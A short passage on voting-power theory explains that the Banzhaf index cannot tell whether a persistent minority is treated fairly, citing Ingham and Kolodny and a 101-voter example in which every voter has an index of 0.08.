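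The index also can't show whether a rule treats a persistent minority fairly. Ingham and Kolodny point out that a measure that ignores opinions cannot distinguish members of such a minority from everyone else. In a town of 101 voters where the same 61 people always outvote the same 40, all 101 have a Banzhaf index of 0.08.
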